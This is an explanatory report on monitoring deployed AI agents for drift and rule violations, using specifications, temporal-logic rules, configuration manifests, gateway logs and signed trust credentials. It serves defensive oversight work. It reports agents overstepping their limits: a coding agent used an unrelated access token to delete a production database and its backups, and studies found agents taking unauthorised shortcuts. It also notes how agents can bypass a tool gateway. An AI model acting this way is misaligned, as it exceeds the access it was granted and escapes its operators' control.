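# Monitoring deployed AI agents for behavioural drift and verifying their trust credentials

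## Agents, specifications, drift and trust credentials

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, such as looking up a record, paying out money or sending an email. Companies test agents before deploying them, but the tests cover a limited set of situations and one version of the agent, and neither stays representative for long. After deployment, the operator can monitor the agent with software that tracks and evaluates its actions, to detect when it breaks a rule or its usual behaviour changes. A bank, supplier or other outsider that the agent contacts can also ask for a trust credential, which is a digitally signed set of claims about the agent, such as who operates it or which tests it passed.

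Monitoring AI agents for drift and verifying their trust credentials are both new practices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology were still at an early stage. The word "agent" has no agreed meaning either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions: OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic's emphasis is more useful for monitoring because operators can record, limit and stop tool calls.

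### The refund agent

For example, a retailer might deploy a customer service agent that can read orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and send email. The agent must check the order before issuing any refund and must not send customer data outside the company.

Those two sentences are a small specification. A specification is a written statement of what an agent must, may and must not do, precise enough to judge a run against. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from request to result. Its trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations.

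Writing a rule that is precise enough is hard. When the agent emails a customer about her own order, it sends customer data outside the company. The rule, read literally, forbids this, though the retailer presumably didn't intend it to.

### How the agent works, and why its runs differ

A customer asks for a refund because her kettle arrived broken. The software around the model assembles a text, called the context, which contains the agent's instructions, the list of tools, the conversation so far and any stored or retrieved material, such as the refund policy. It passes the context to the model. The model produces more text, which the software reads as a tool call to look up the order. The order database returns an observation (one kettle, $60, delivered on Tuesday), the software adds it to the context, and the model runs again. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply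 or the software stops it.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. The agent is in a state S, the model generates an output Y, the software parses Y into an action A, the outside world returns an observation O, and these together form the next state S′. Their notation helps locate where two runs of the same request can diverge.

The best-known place is the step from S to Y. A model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

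p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

In a toy example, Hydari and Iqbal give a support agent four possible next moves with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With the temperature setting, T, at 1, the agent looks up the order (probability 0.637), escalates to a human (0.202), asks a clarifying question (0.142) or denies the request (0.019). About one in five customers with the same complaint would therefore go to a human first. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 0.453. Runs that start with different moves then receive different observations, so they tend to diverge further.

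Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the highest-scoring token every time, but often does not make outputs repeatable. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, and occasionally which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, now an old model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Caching can also change outputs. In the experiments of *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), where every request ran alone, replies repeated token for token with the cache switched off, but could change when the server reused stored computations from text it had already processed.

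The environment an agent reaches through its tools also changes, and no model setting can keep it constant. For example, the order database changes, a return window closes at midnight, or a payment service times out.

To measure consistency on whole tasks, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. Some of the tasks came from a customer service simulation in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Every model scored low, including ones from 2026. The agents tended to choose the same kinds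 of action in each run but in a different sequence. This matters for the refund agent because half of its specification concerns sequence, and it breaches that half if it pays out before looking at the order.

One run, then, is weak evidence of how an agent generally behaves. It can still be conclusive evidence that the agent broke a rule.

### Violation and drift

A violation is a breach of the specification in a particular run. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour relative to its baseline, which is the measured behaviour of the version that the operator accepted. An operator can prove a violation from a single trace, but can only establish drift by comparing many runs with the baseline.

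Suppose the refund agent granted 40 of every 100 requests during acceptance testing and always looked at the order first. Four things might happen next.

| | Behaviour of the refund agent after release |
|---|---|
| Neither violation nor drift | It grants 38 requests in 100 one week and 41 the next. Wording varies. Every refund follows a check of the order. |
| Violation, no drift | One afternoon it refunds $80 without opening the order. Thousands of runs before and after match the baseline. |
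| Drift, no violation | It comes to grant 60 requests in 100 and stays there. Each refund is under $200 and follows a check. |
| Both | After an update it skips the check in one refund out of 20, week after week. |

A violation without drift is easy to underrate because the customer may see no sign of it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk with seven tools in which the refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payment service would. If the agent skips the check on a valid full-price claim, the customer still gets the right amount and the same reply, and only the trace is different.

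A violation can also occur when nothing has changed. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut next to a permitted route, with no attacker involved. The models that completed at least 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job within bounds, so the tasks seldom forced a model to overstep. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the models, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that agents can overstep from the start. If an accepted version of the refund agent skips the check once in a thousand refunds and continues at that rate, it will keep producing violations without drifting.

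A single run can also do serious damage that statistics on earlier runs cannot undo. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company serving car rental firms. In April, the agent encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups.

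An agent can also drift without breaking any rules. If a retailer's agent goes from approving 40 in 100 refund requests to approving 60, software that checks each run against the rules won't detect the change. At 10,000 requests a month and $50 a refund, the retailer would pay out an extra $100,000 a month. Drift like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. A new version of the model may be approving claims on weaker evidence, or the retailer may have sold a bad batch of kettles, in which case the extra refunds are justified.

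"Drift" has at least three other senses in the literature. Cao and colleagues use "authorization drift" for a violation within one run. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for an agent that wanders from its goal partway through a task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* applies the term to variation between repeated runs, which for an operator is part of the baseline.

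### What can change after testing

The model can change even if the operator changes nothing. Most operators call a model by name through a provider's interface, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may put a new version behind the same name without announcing it. OpenAI's replies include an identifier that helps customers notice such changes.

An agent's behaviour can also drift when the software, settings and instructions around its model change. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which controls both the model and what surrounds it. Users complained in March and April 2026 that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model itself. On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. On March 26 it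 introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, leaving the agent with less and less record of why it had started the work. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, which broader tests later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The drift involved no reported rule-breaking and was hard to detect, because the three changes affected different users on different dates, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problem.

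Tools change when someone renames a field, alters a date format or adds a function. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models still performed well when tool interfaces were rearranged, although they tested only some of the changes that occur in practice. Rewording the task without changing its meaning hurt performance more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Editing an agent's instructions for clarity is therefore probably riskier than renaming a field.

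Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and a rule can weaken when it is stored in memory. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is told not to delete anything outside one directory but later retrieves the instruction as "clean up irrelevant files". The paper also describes authority widening as one agent hands work to another, until permission to read becomes permission to edit. The refund agent would face this problem if the retailer's warehouse agent began telling it that a refund was already approved.

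Customers supply the refund agent's inputs and learn which ones work. One test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) asks an agent for a short update on a support ticket in which the customer has written that a staff member already agreed to a full refund and a discount. If the refund agent believes one such claim and pays without checking, it commits a violation. If other customers hear that the claim works and start making it, the distribution of the agent's behaviour also shifts, even though the retailer has changed nothing.

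An operator can keep a configuration manifest, a versioned list of the model, instructions, tools, memory sources and permissions that shape the agent, and check it when the agent's behaviour changes. The manifest will show an edited instruction, but not a silent model update, a new habit among customers or a change in another company's agent. The operator can detect those only by monitoring the agent's behaviour.

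### Hashes, signatures and who relies on them

Outsiders cannot watch the refund agent at work, so they have to rely on statements about it. Two cryptographic techniques let them check those statements.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing "$200" to "$2000" in the refund agent's instructions gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) shows a record for a reviewing agent that includes the agent's version, the exact model version and the SHA-256 digest of the policy document the agent worked from. Anyone with a copy of the policy can later recompute the digest and check whether the text is the same.

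A digest alone does not show who vouches for a file, and a forger could replace both the file and its digest. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing software combines the private key with a document's digest to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the document. A match shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

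A trust credential combines these elements in an exchange among three parties. Suppose the retailer's payment company wants some assurance before it accepts refund instructions from software. A testing firm examines the refund agent and signs a credential stating that the retailer operates it and that a configuration with a certain digest passed certain tests. The testing firm is the issuer, and the agent, which presents the credential, is the holder. The payment company is the verifier. It checks the signature against the testing firm's public key, then decides how far to trust that firm's judgement. The retailer could sign the claims itself, and the signature would verify equally well, but the payment company would then have only the retailer's word about the tests.

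### Four questions about an agent

In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reported that US banks were blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, even when customers had given the agents their login details, while exploring forms of controlled access. A correct password identifies an account, but it does not show which software entered it or what the customer wanted that software to do. People tend to confuse four questions here, and answering one does not answer the others.

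*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) shows that an agent can be identified at several levels. A digest of the weights identifies the model, which thousands of companies may share. A digest of the instructions helps to identify the configured agent, and a short-lived certificate identifies one running copy. According to figures the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. If a refund agent shares a key with four other programs, the payment log cannot show which program made a payment.

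An agent's permissions determine what it may do. Each permission lets the agent perform named actions on named resources for a limited time, and traces back to a person or organisation with the authority to grant it. Permissions can change while the agent's identity stays the same, for example if the retailer cuts the refund limit from $200 to $50 overnight. An agent can also be technically able to do something it has no permission to do, as happened with the token at PocketOS.

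An agent's test results apply to the particular tasks and configuration tested, on the date of the test. Rao and colleagues stress that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. Passing a hundred refund cases does not show that a retailer's agent can handle a customer's threat of legal action, and if the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, the earlier results no longer describe the agent in use.

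Only observation of the running agent can show how it is behaving now. Rao and colleagues distinguish monitoring whether a system still works as intended from monitoring whether it follows the applicable rules, which roughly matches the distinction between drift and violation. A credential cannot replace either kind of monitoring because, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. For example, the payment company might verify the refund agent's identity, permissions and certificate of last month's tests on a morning when the agent has begun paying refunds without opening the orders.

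## Writing a specification that software can check

The monitoring software, or monitor, can detect that a refund agent has begun paying without opening the orders only if it has a rule it can apply to a trace. The retailer starts with a prose policy written for staff, who fill its gaps with common sense. To turn that policy into a specification, the retailer has to decide, for each sentence, which recorded facts would show that the agent had broken it.

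The ban on sending customer data outside the company, read literally, stops the agent from emailing a customer about her own order. The retailer can fix this by allowing the agent to send email only to the address on the order it is handling or to an address at the retailer's own domain. A short program can compare the recipient with these addresses, because the trace contains both the recipient and the order record. Under the new rule, a customer who writes from a new address gets no reply by email until somebody updates her order. The retailer should decide whether to accept that, rather than leave the decision to the programmer.

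### The parts of a behaviour contract

Programmers can already write checkable specifications using Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, in which they state what must be true before a piece of software runs, what must be true afterwards and what must hold throughout. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts this method to agents, using a behaviour contract with five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G).

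| Part | What it contains | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| C: context and preconditions | The caller's authority, the state of the session, the evidence the agent must have | The customer has logged in; the order record and the refund policy are available |
| I: inputs | The requests that the contract covers | A refund request about one order |
| A: acceptable outcomes | A class of results, any of which will do | A refund of the right amount, a denial that cites the policy, or a handover to staff |
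| V: verdict | A procedure for grading the trace | Code checks the tool calls and amounts; a grader checks that the explanation fits the policy |
| G: limits | Ceilings on time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute prohibitions | At most 20 tool calls; never more than $200 |

The acceptable outcomes form a class because correct runs differ. The agent may read the refund policy before or after it reads the order, and it can word its reply in many ways, so comparing each run with a single reference transcript would reject correct runs.

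A verdict can be pass, fail or, when the grader could not reach a conclusion, indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule leaves it out of the score and reports it separately. Without a convention like this, a run that could not be graded might be counted as a pass.

The preconditions matter most when evidence is missing. Song demonstrates this with a small program, containing no language model, that allocates electricity demand across two data centres. Demand was 600 kW, one site had 400 kW to spare, and the other site's record was missing. A version with a common coding shortcut treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kW. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site whose record was missing. When the record existed and showed zero, both versions correctly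 reported the shortage. The refund agent could make the same mistake if the order database timed out and it told the customer she had no order. Its contract should therefore distinguish a failed lookup from an empty result. After a failed lookup, the agent must hold off or hand the case over. The retailer has to decide whether an empty result proves there is no order.

An agent could obey every prohibition by handing all its customers to staff. Song therefore also counts avoidable handovers, in which the agent already had the evidence and authority to finish the job.

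The contract also sets the pass mark for tests. For safety rules, Song requires a test case to pass every one of three to five repeated trials. This is stricter than averaging the results, but passing is still weak evidence that the agent has no rare faults. An agent that skips the order check once in a thousand refunds would pass 100 trials in a row about 90% of the time.

Song describes a method but gives no measurements of how well it works on a live agent. The paper's second case study, about moderating product reviews, uses figures that Song says are invented.

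### Hard rules, soft rules and a bound on drift

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) relies more on mathematics. Its contract also begins with preconditions but divides the remaining rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. For the refund agent, the $200 limit would be a hard rule and a polite tone would be a soft one. A recovery mechanism maps a broken soft rule to corrective actions, such as rewriting a curt reply.

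Since agents behave randomly, Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. Over a session, the agent must meet two requirements, each with probability at least p. It must keep all its hard rules, and whenever the share of broken soft rules exceeds δ, it must bring that share back to δ or below within k steps. With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it has three steps to get back to at most one.

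A recovery mechanism can greatly raise the chance that a long session ends with no unrepaired slips. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of slips, the chance that no slip is left unrepaired is at least 95%. The second figure also counts sessions in which the agent slipped and recovered, so it is only useful for rules that the retailer has correctly classed as soft. The agent can apologise for a rude sentence, but the retailer may never get a mistaken refund back.

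Bhardwaj also scores how far an agent has moved from its reference behaviour. The score D is a weighted sum of the share of rules currently broken and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent mix of actions and a reference mix. That divergence is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. The paper's main theorem assumes that D changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is a constant push away from the specification, γ is the strength of a correction that grows in proportion to D, and σ dW is random noise. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The push and the correction balance when α = γD, so D settles around an average of α/γ, with variance σ²/(2γ). If α were 0.02 and γ were 0.1, the average would be 0.2.

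The theorem holds for any quantity that follows the equation, but applying it to a real agent assumes that the agent does too. Some of the changes that worry operators don't fit. For example, a provider that replaces the model overnight causes a sudden jump rather than the constant push in the equation. The condition Bhardwaj highlights, γ > α, is also weak by itself, because it only keeps the average below 1, which is already the highest value the score can take. To get a useful bound, an operator would have to estimate α and γ from recorded sessions and check that the sessions fit the equation. Even then, the bound would describe movement within a session, not drift across many runs.

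Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules, which agents must never break, ranged from 88% to 100%, so the contracts did not stop every breach. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, which is unsurprising because those without had no contract to check against.

Contracts are harder to keep across a chain of agents. If five agents each keep their contracts with probability 0.95 and each of the four handovers succeeds with probability 0.98, Bhardwaj's formula gives the whole chain about a 71% chance of success. The formula assumes that the agents fail independently once they receive good inputs, which is doubtful when they share a model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same framework without that assumption. The similarly named *Agent Contracts* (2026) instead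 covers the time and resource budgets that agents pass on when they delegate work.

### Two rules in temporal logic

Both kinds of contract need individual rules that software can check. Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for rules about the order of events. Its version for finite traces suits agents because their runs end.

The notation starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no tests on a single action. For example, "refund" is true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and "check" is true where it looks up the order and gets the record back. Operators combine propositions over time. G p means p holds at every step from now on, and F p means p holds now or at some later step. X p means there is a next step and p holds there. The formula p U q means q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step from now until just before that one. The signs ¬, ∨ and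 → mean "not", "or" and "if … then".

The first rule is that the agent issues no refund before it has checked the order:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The left half covers runs in which the agent checks the order at some point, and it forbids refunds until then. The right half covers runs with no refund. It is needed because U requires the check to happen, so a run in which a customer only asked about opening hours would otherwise fail.

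The second rule is that a confirmation eventually follows every refund:

G (refund → F confirm)

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses formulas of both shapes. The system turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one action at a time and changes state depending on the action. The table gives the machines for the two refund rules. Each cell under an action shows the next state.

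| Machine and current state | check | refund | confirm | If the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order rule: unchecked (start) | checked | broken | unchecked | pass |
| Order rule: checked | checked | checked | checked | pass |
| Order rule: broken | broken | broken | broken | fail |
| Confirmation rule: settled (start) | settled | owed | settled | pass |
| Confirmation rule: owed | owed | owed | settled | fail |

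The trace "check, refund, confirm" passes both rules. The order machine moves from "unchecked" to "checked" at the check and stays there. The confirmation machine stays in "settled" during the check, moves to "owed" at the refund and returns to "settled" at the confirmation.

If the agent pays first, the trace is "refund, check, confirm". The order machine moves to "broken" at the first action, and no later action leads out of that state, so checking the order afterwards doesn't help. The confirmation machine accepts this trace but rejects "check, refund, end", which the order machine accepts.

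An operator can use these machines to check recorded runs or to check each action before it executes, with the same rules in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues also let a contract state an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the assumption fails, the agent isn't held responsible. This helps distinguish a faulty agent from a faulty database, but the choice of assumption matters. A retailer that wrote "customers tell the truth" as an assumption would excuse the agent for every refund it paid on a false claim.

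### Why an unfinished run can leave a verdict open

Suppose the agent has checked the order and paid the refund, and the customer is still online. The confirmation machine is in the "owed" state. The agent hasn't yet satisfied the rule, but it can still do so with its next message.

For this reason Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts on an unfinished trace. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if nothing the agent does later could change the result. Otherwise it is currently satisfied or currently violated, depending on whether the trace would satisfy the rule if the run stopped now. The order rule is currently satisfied in "unchecked", permanently satisfied in "checked" and permanently violated in "broken". The confirmation rule never gets a permanent verdict, because a later confirmation can always satisfy it and a later refund can always leave it unsatisfied again.

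Only the end of the run decides the confirmation rule, so the operator has to define when a run ends. If a customer leaves a chat window open for three days and the software treats the session as live, an unconfirmed refund is not yet a violation. The usual remedy is a deadline. The formula

G (refund → X confirm)

requires the confirmation to be the agent's very next action, and any other action then violates the rule for good. A retailer could instead allow three actions, or ten minutes if the trace has timestamps. Bhardwaj gives soft rules a deadline for the same reason, on the grounds that a promise to recover at some unspecified time is in practice no promise.

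### Rules that need judgement

The two machines need only the names, results and order of the tool calls, but checking many sentences in a real policy requires more information. Xiao and colleagues wrote rules for τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with written policies, and included only the 37 they could check from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out rules that depended on facts in the simulated company's database.

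A rule can be factual and still be impossible to check from the trace. For "Refund only items that arrived damaged", the trace may contain only the customer's claim. The retailer can fix this by requiring evidence, such as a photograph or a courier's report, and checking that the agent obtained it before paying the refund. That changes the policy, and some honest customers may be refused because they have no photograph.

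No extra record would let software fully check whether an agent was "fair to the customer". The retailer can still require the agent to open the order before denying a request, cite the clause it relied on and explain how to appeal, all of which software can check. An agent could do all this and still read the policy in a mean-spirited way, so the retailer also needs a person or a second model to grade a sample of runs against a written rubric with examples. Song recommends that at least two experts label the same cases independently before anyone relies on the labels, and notes that persistent disagreement usually points to an ambiguous rule. If two experienced managers can't agree on whether a denial was fair, a model's fairness score means little. Song checks safety rules with code instead of leaving them to graders.

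Software can also decide when a case needs a person. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) points out that a refund within an agent's limit may still require a manager or the customer's explicit consent. Under its framework, an action can be permitted, sent for review or denied, and when several sets of rules apply, the strictest outcome is used. The retailer might send a case to review when a customer makes a third claim in a month or mentions a lawyer. A program can count claims, and can at least search for the word "lawyer", without having to judge what is fair.

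### How often translation goes wrong

Few people who write refund policies can write temporal logic, so one option is to have a language model translate for them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. Its main evidence is that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language captured what the text meant.

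Those numbers are old and come from a different kind of task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. The problems came from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The 24.8% came from GPT-4o, which was given no examples, and the 34.2% from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task. A translation only had to describe the starting position and the goal correctly, so the benchmark didn't test rules about behaviour. Many errors occurred simply because the models declared types of object that the supplied domain didn't use, probably a pattern learned from their training data.

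The more durable finding is that the planning software would have accepted most of GPT-4o's wrong translations and solved the wrong problem. The software could read 96.1% of all GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4% described a problem that it could solve.

Newer results on temporal logic itself are mixed. In May, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) described a specialised translator that produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored about 15% on the same test when each was given five examples. In August, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reported that contemporary models, with only a few examples in the prompt, achieved perfect or near-perfect scores on most of its benchmark. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the gap between them can't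 be attributed to better models alone. The contemporary models did best when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span, even if people had rated it hard. The refund rules have that structure, so the review's figure is probably much too pessimistic for a current model translating them.

The errors that remained in August were not harmless. On one requirement, models repeatedly wrote the if-then in the wrong direction. Applied to the confirmation rule, that mistake gives

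G (confirm → F refund)

or "a refund eventually follows every confirmation". The formula is well formed. It fails the good trace check, refund, confirm, because no refund follows the confirmation. It passes check, refund, end, the run in which the agent never confirms anything. A monitor with this rule would raise alarms about good runs and stay silent about the violation it was meant to catch.

### Testing the specification

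Two short traces are enough to expose the reversed rule, so every rule should come with at least one trace that it must pass and one that it must fail. People should write these traces from the policy, because traces written from the formula would repeat its mistakes. Song suggests starting with 8 to 20 situations for one consequential decision, covering ordinary requests, borderline requests, failures such as a database outage, and hostile customers.

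Test traces also reveal faults in rules that a careful reader would approve. The order rule above has one. Suppose that a customer asks about two orders, and the agent checks the first and refunds the second. The machine moves to "checked" at the first action and permits every refund after it. To fix this, the software can keep a list of the order numbers that the agent has looked up and test each refund against it:

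G ¬(refund for an order not on the list)

The confirmation rule has a similar gap, since one message settles any number of earlier refunds.

A specification can also miss unsafe behaviour because nobody wrote a rule for it. Xiao and colleagues ran their rules over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from a benchmark of standard operating procedures and caught 75.1% of them. When they gave the software perfect knowledge of the most influential fact it had to read from the trace, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to gaps in the rules' coverage. Reading traces more accurately can't close these gaps, so the operator has to look for harmful runs that passed every rule and work out what rule would have caught them.

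Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft each formula and translate it back into ordinary language for a person to review. This lets a manager who can't read logic take part, but a tired reader can miss the difference between "a confirmation follows every refund" and its reverse, so the back-translation works better when reviewers also have the test traces.

Rules can also conflict. One department might require the confirmation to come immediately after a refund, while another requires an entry in the accounts to come immediately after it. Xiao and colleagues use a solver to test whether all the rules can hold together. This pair would pass such a test on its own, because a run with no refunds satisfies both rules. The conflict appears only when the tester adds the condition that at least one refund takes place.

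Replaying recorded runs shows which rules fire most often. On τ²-bench, the policies forbid an agent from sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7, a model from 2025, broke that rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that otherwise succeeded. Removing the rule raised the share of tasks that the model completed without a violation in all four attempts from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. An operator who saw only the results with the rule in force might have withdrawn the agent over formatting. If nearly every successful run breaks a rule, operators should review the rule before acting on its alarms.

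Policies change, so the specification needs version control. Song gives each rule a permanent identifier, such as R03, and never reuses the number after retiring the rule, so old traces and tests still refer to the right text. An automated check confirms that every rule has at least one test situation and one piece of software that evaluates it. The business owner approves the intended behaviour, and the version number rises only when that behaviour changes. Kaul and colleagues have the owner sign each version and identify it by its hash. For agents that improve their own prompts or tools, Song also forbids the software that proposes a change from editing the criteria that will score it.

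## Recording an agent's configuration and actions

The retailer cannot apply a rule such as "no refund before a check of the order" if nobody recorded the check. To apply its specification, or to show an outsider that it did, the retailer needs the configuration manifest of the agent version that ran and a trace of that version's actions.

### The configuration manifest

The refund agent's manifest might look like this.

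| Field | Entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and operator | Refund agent, run by the retailer | Separates it from the warehouse agent |
| Model | Provider, exact version name, temperature, reasoning setting | Any of these can alter behaviour |
| Instructions | Digest of the full text | Reveals an edit from $200 to $2000 |
| Surrounding software | Version of the code that assembles the context and runs the loop | The bug that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning was in this layer |
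| Tools | Name, description, input format and version of order lookup, refund and email | A renamed field can change how the agent uses a tool |
| Memory sources | Digest of the refund policy; name of the store that holds the agent's notes | Retrieved text enters the context |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $200; email only to the order's address or the retailer's domain | Fixes what the agent could do at the time |
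| Specification | Version and digest of the rules | Shows which rules applied to a run |

The retailer's software hashes each long item, such as the instructions, and writes the digest into the manifest. It then hashes the manifest to get one identifier for the whole configuration. Editing a word of the instructions changes their digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the identifier.

A hash function works on exact characters, so listing the same tools in a different order would also produce a new identifier. The software therefore has to write the fields in a fixed order and format. The deployment date belongs in a separate record, or restarting an unchanged agent would give it a new identifier. The digest doesn't show how much has changed, so the retailer should keep the old manifests and the files they refer to for comparison.

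Notes that the agent writes for itself are awkward to include in the manifest. If the manifest contained a digest of them, the identifier would change after nearly every run, and the baseline would describe a configuration that no longer existed. A more practical approach is for the manifest to name the store that holds the notes and for the trace to record the notes the agent retrieved.

The biggest gap is still that a provider can update a hosted model without telling the retailer. The retailer has no copy of the model to hash and can record only its name, so the manifest's digest stays the same after an update. Requesting a dated version of the model lowers this risk, and logging any version identifier included in each reply catches the changes that the provider discloses. Only tests of the model's behaviour could reveal undisclosed changes.

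### Where to observe the agent

An operator can record an agent's actions at several points, including at a tool gateway. This is a server that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards them to services such as the order database and the payment service.

| Observation point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Its stated reasons and its account of the work | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
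| The surrounding software | The context, the model's output, each tool call and the result | What happens inside a tool, or inside a program that the agent starts |
| The tool gateway | Each call it receives, with arguments, permission and result | The conversation, and any action that takes another route |
| The operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The purpose of an action, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |

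An agent's own report is the weakest evidence of what it did, because the model that made any mistakes also wrote the report. The report is still worth keeping, since it may be the only record of the agent's explanation for denying a request.

For the refund agent, the gateway is probably the best main source of records. The agent has only three tools, and if the gateway runs on a separate machine, the agent cannot edit the gateway's records. A gateway fails when an agent can bypass it. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound, their framework for checking actions before they execute, does not cover an agent that can change an outside system directly. A coding agent that can run commands might find an access token in a file, as the one at PocketOS did, and call a service without using the gateway. Network records would show the unexpected connection, though encryption might hide whether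 the agent had read data or deleted it. For such an agent, an operator needs records from the operating system and network. The refund agent has no command line, so the retailer can probably rely on records from the gateway and the surrounding software.

### A sample trace record

The gateway might record one refund as follows.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 20418, step 2 |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
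| Configuration | Digest of the manifest |
| Action | Refund |
| Arguments | Order 5512, $60 |
| Permission | No. 77, refunds up to $200 |
| Result | Success, payment 90331 |
| Recorded by | Tool gateway |

The order number lets a monitor test whether the agent looked up this order or a different one. The result field needs separate values for "failed" and "found nothing", because the refund agent's contract treats them differently.

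The gateway should write one record when a call arrives and another when the result comes back. If the payment service times out during a refund, the log then shows that the agent attempted the refund and that the outcome is unknown. If the gateway recorded only completed calls, the log would omit a refund that may have gone through.

### Fragmented logs and missing methods

The records of a single refund may be spread over four companies' or departments' machines, and putting them together is a known difficulty. The NIST study by Rao and colleagues drew on workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the researchers followed citations and suggestions from attendees. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

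- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are good
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

The refund agent's trace would help with most of these, but it contains little about whether customers understood the replies and almost nothing about wider effects on society.

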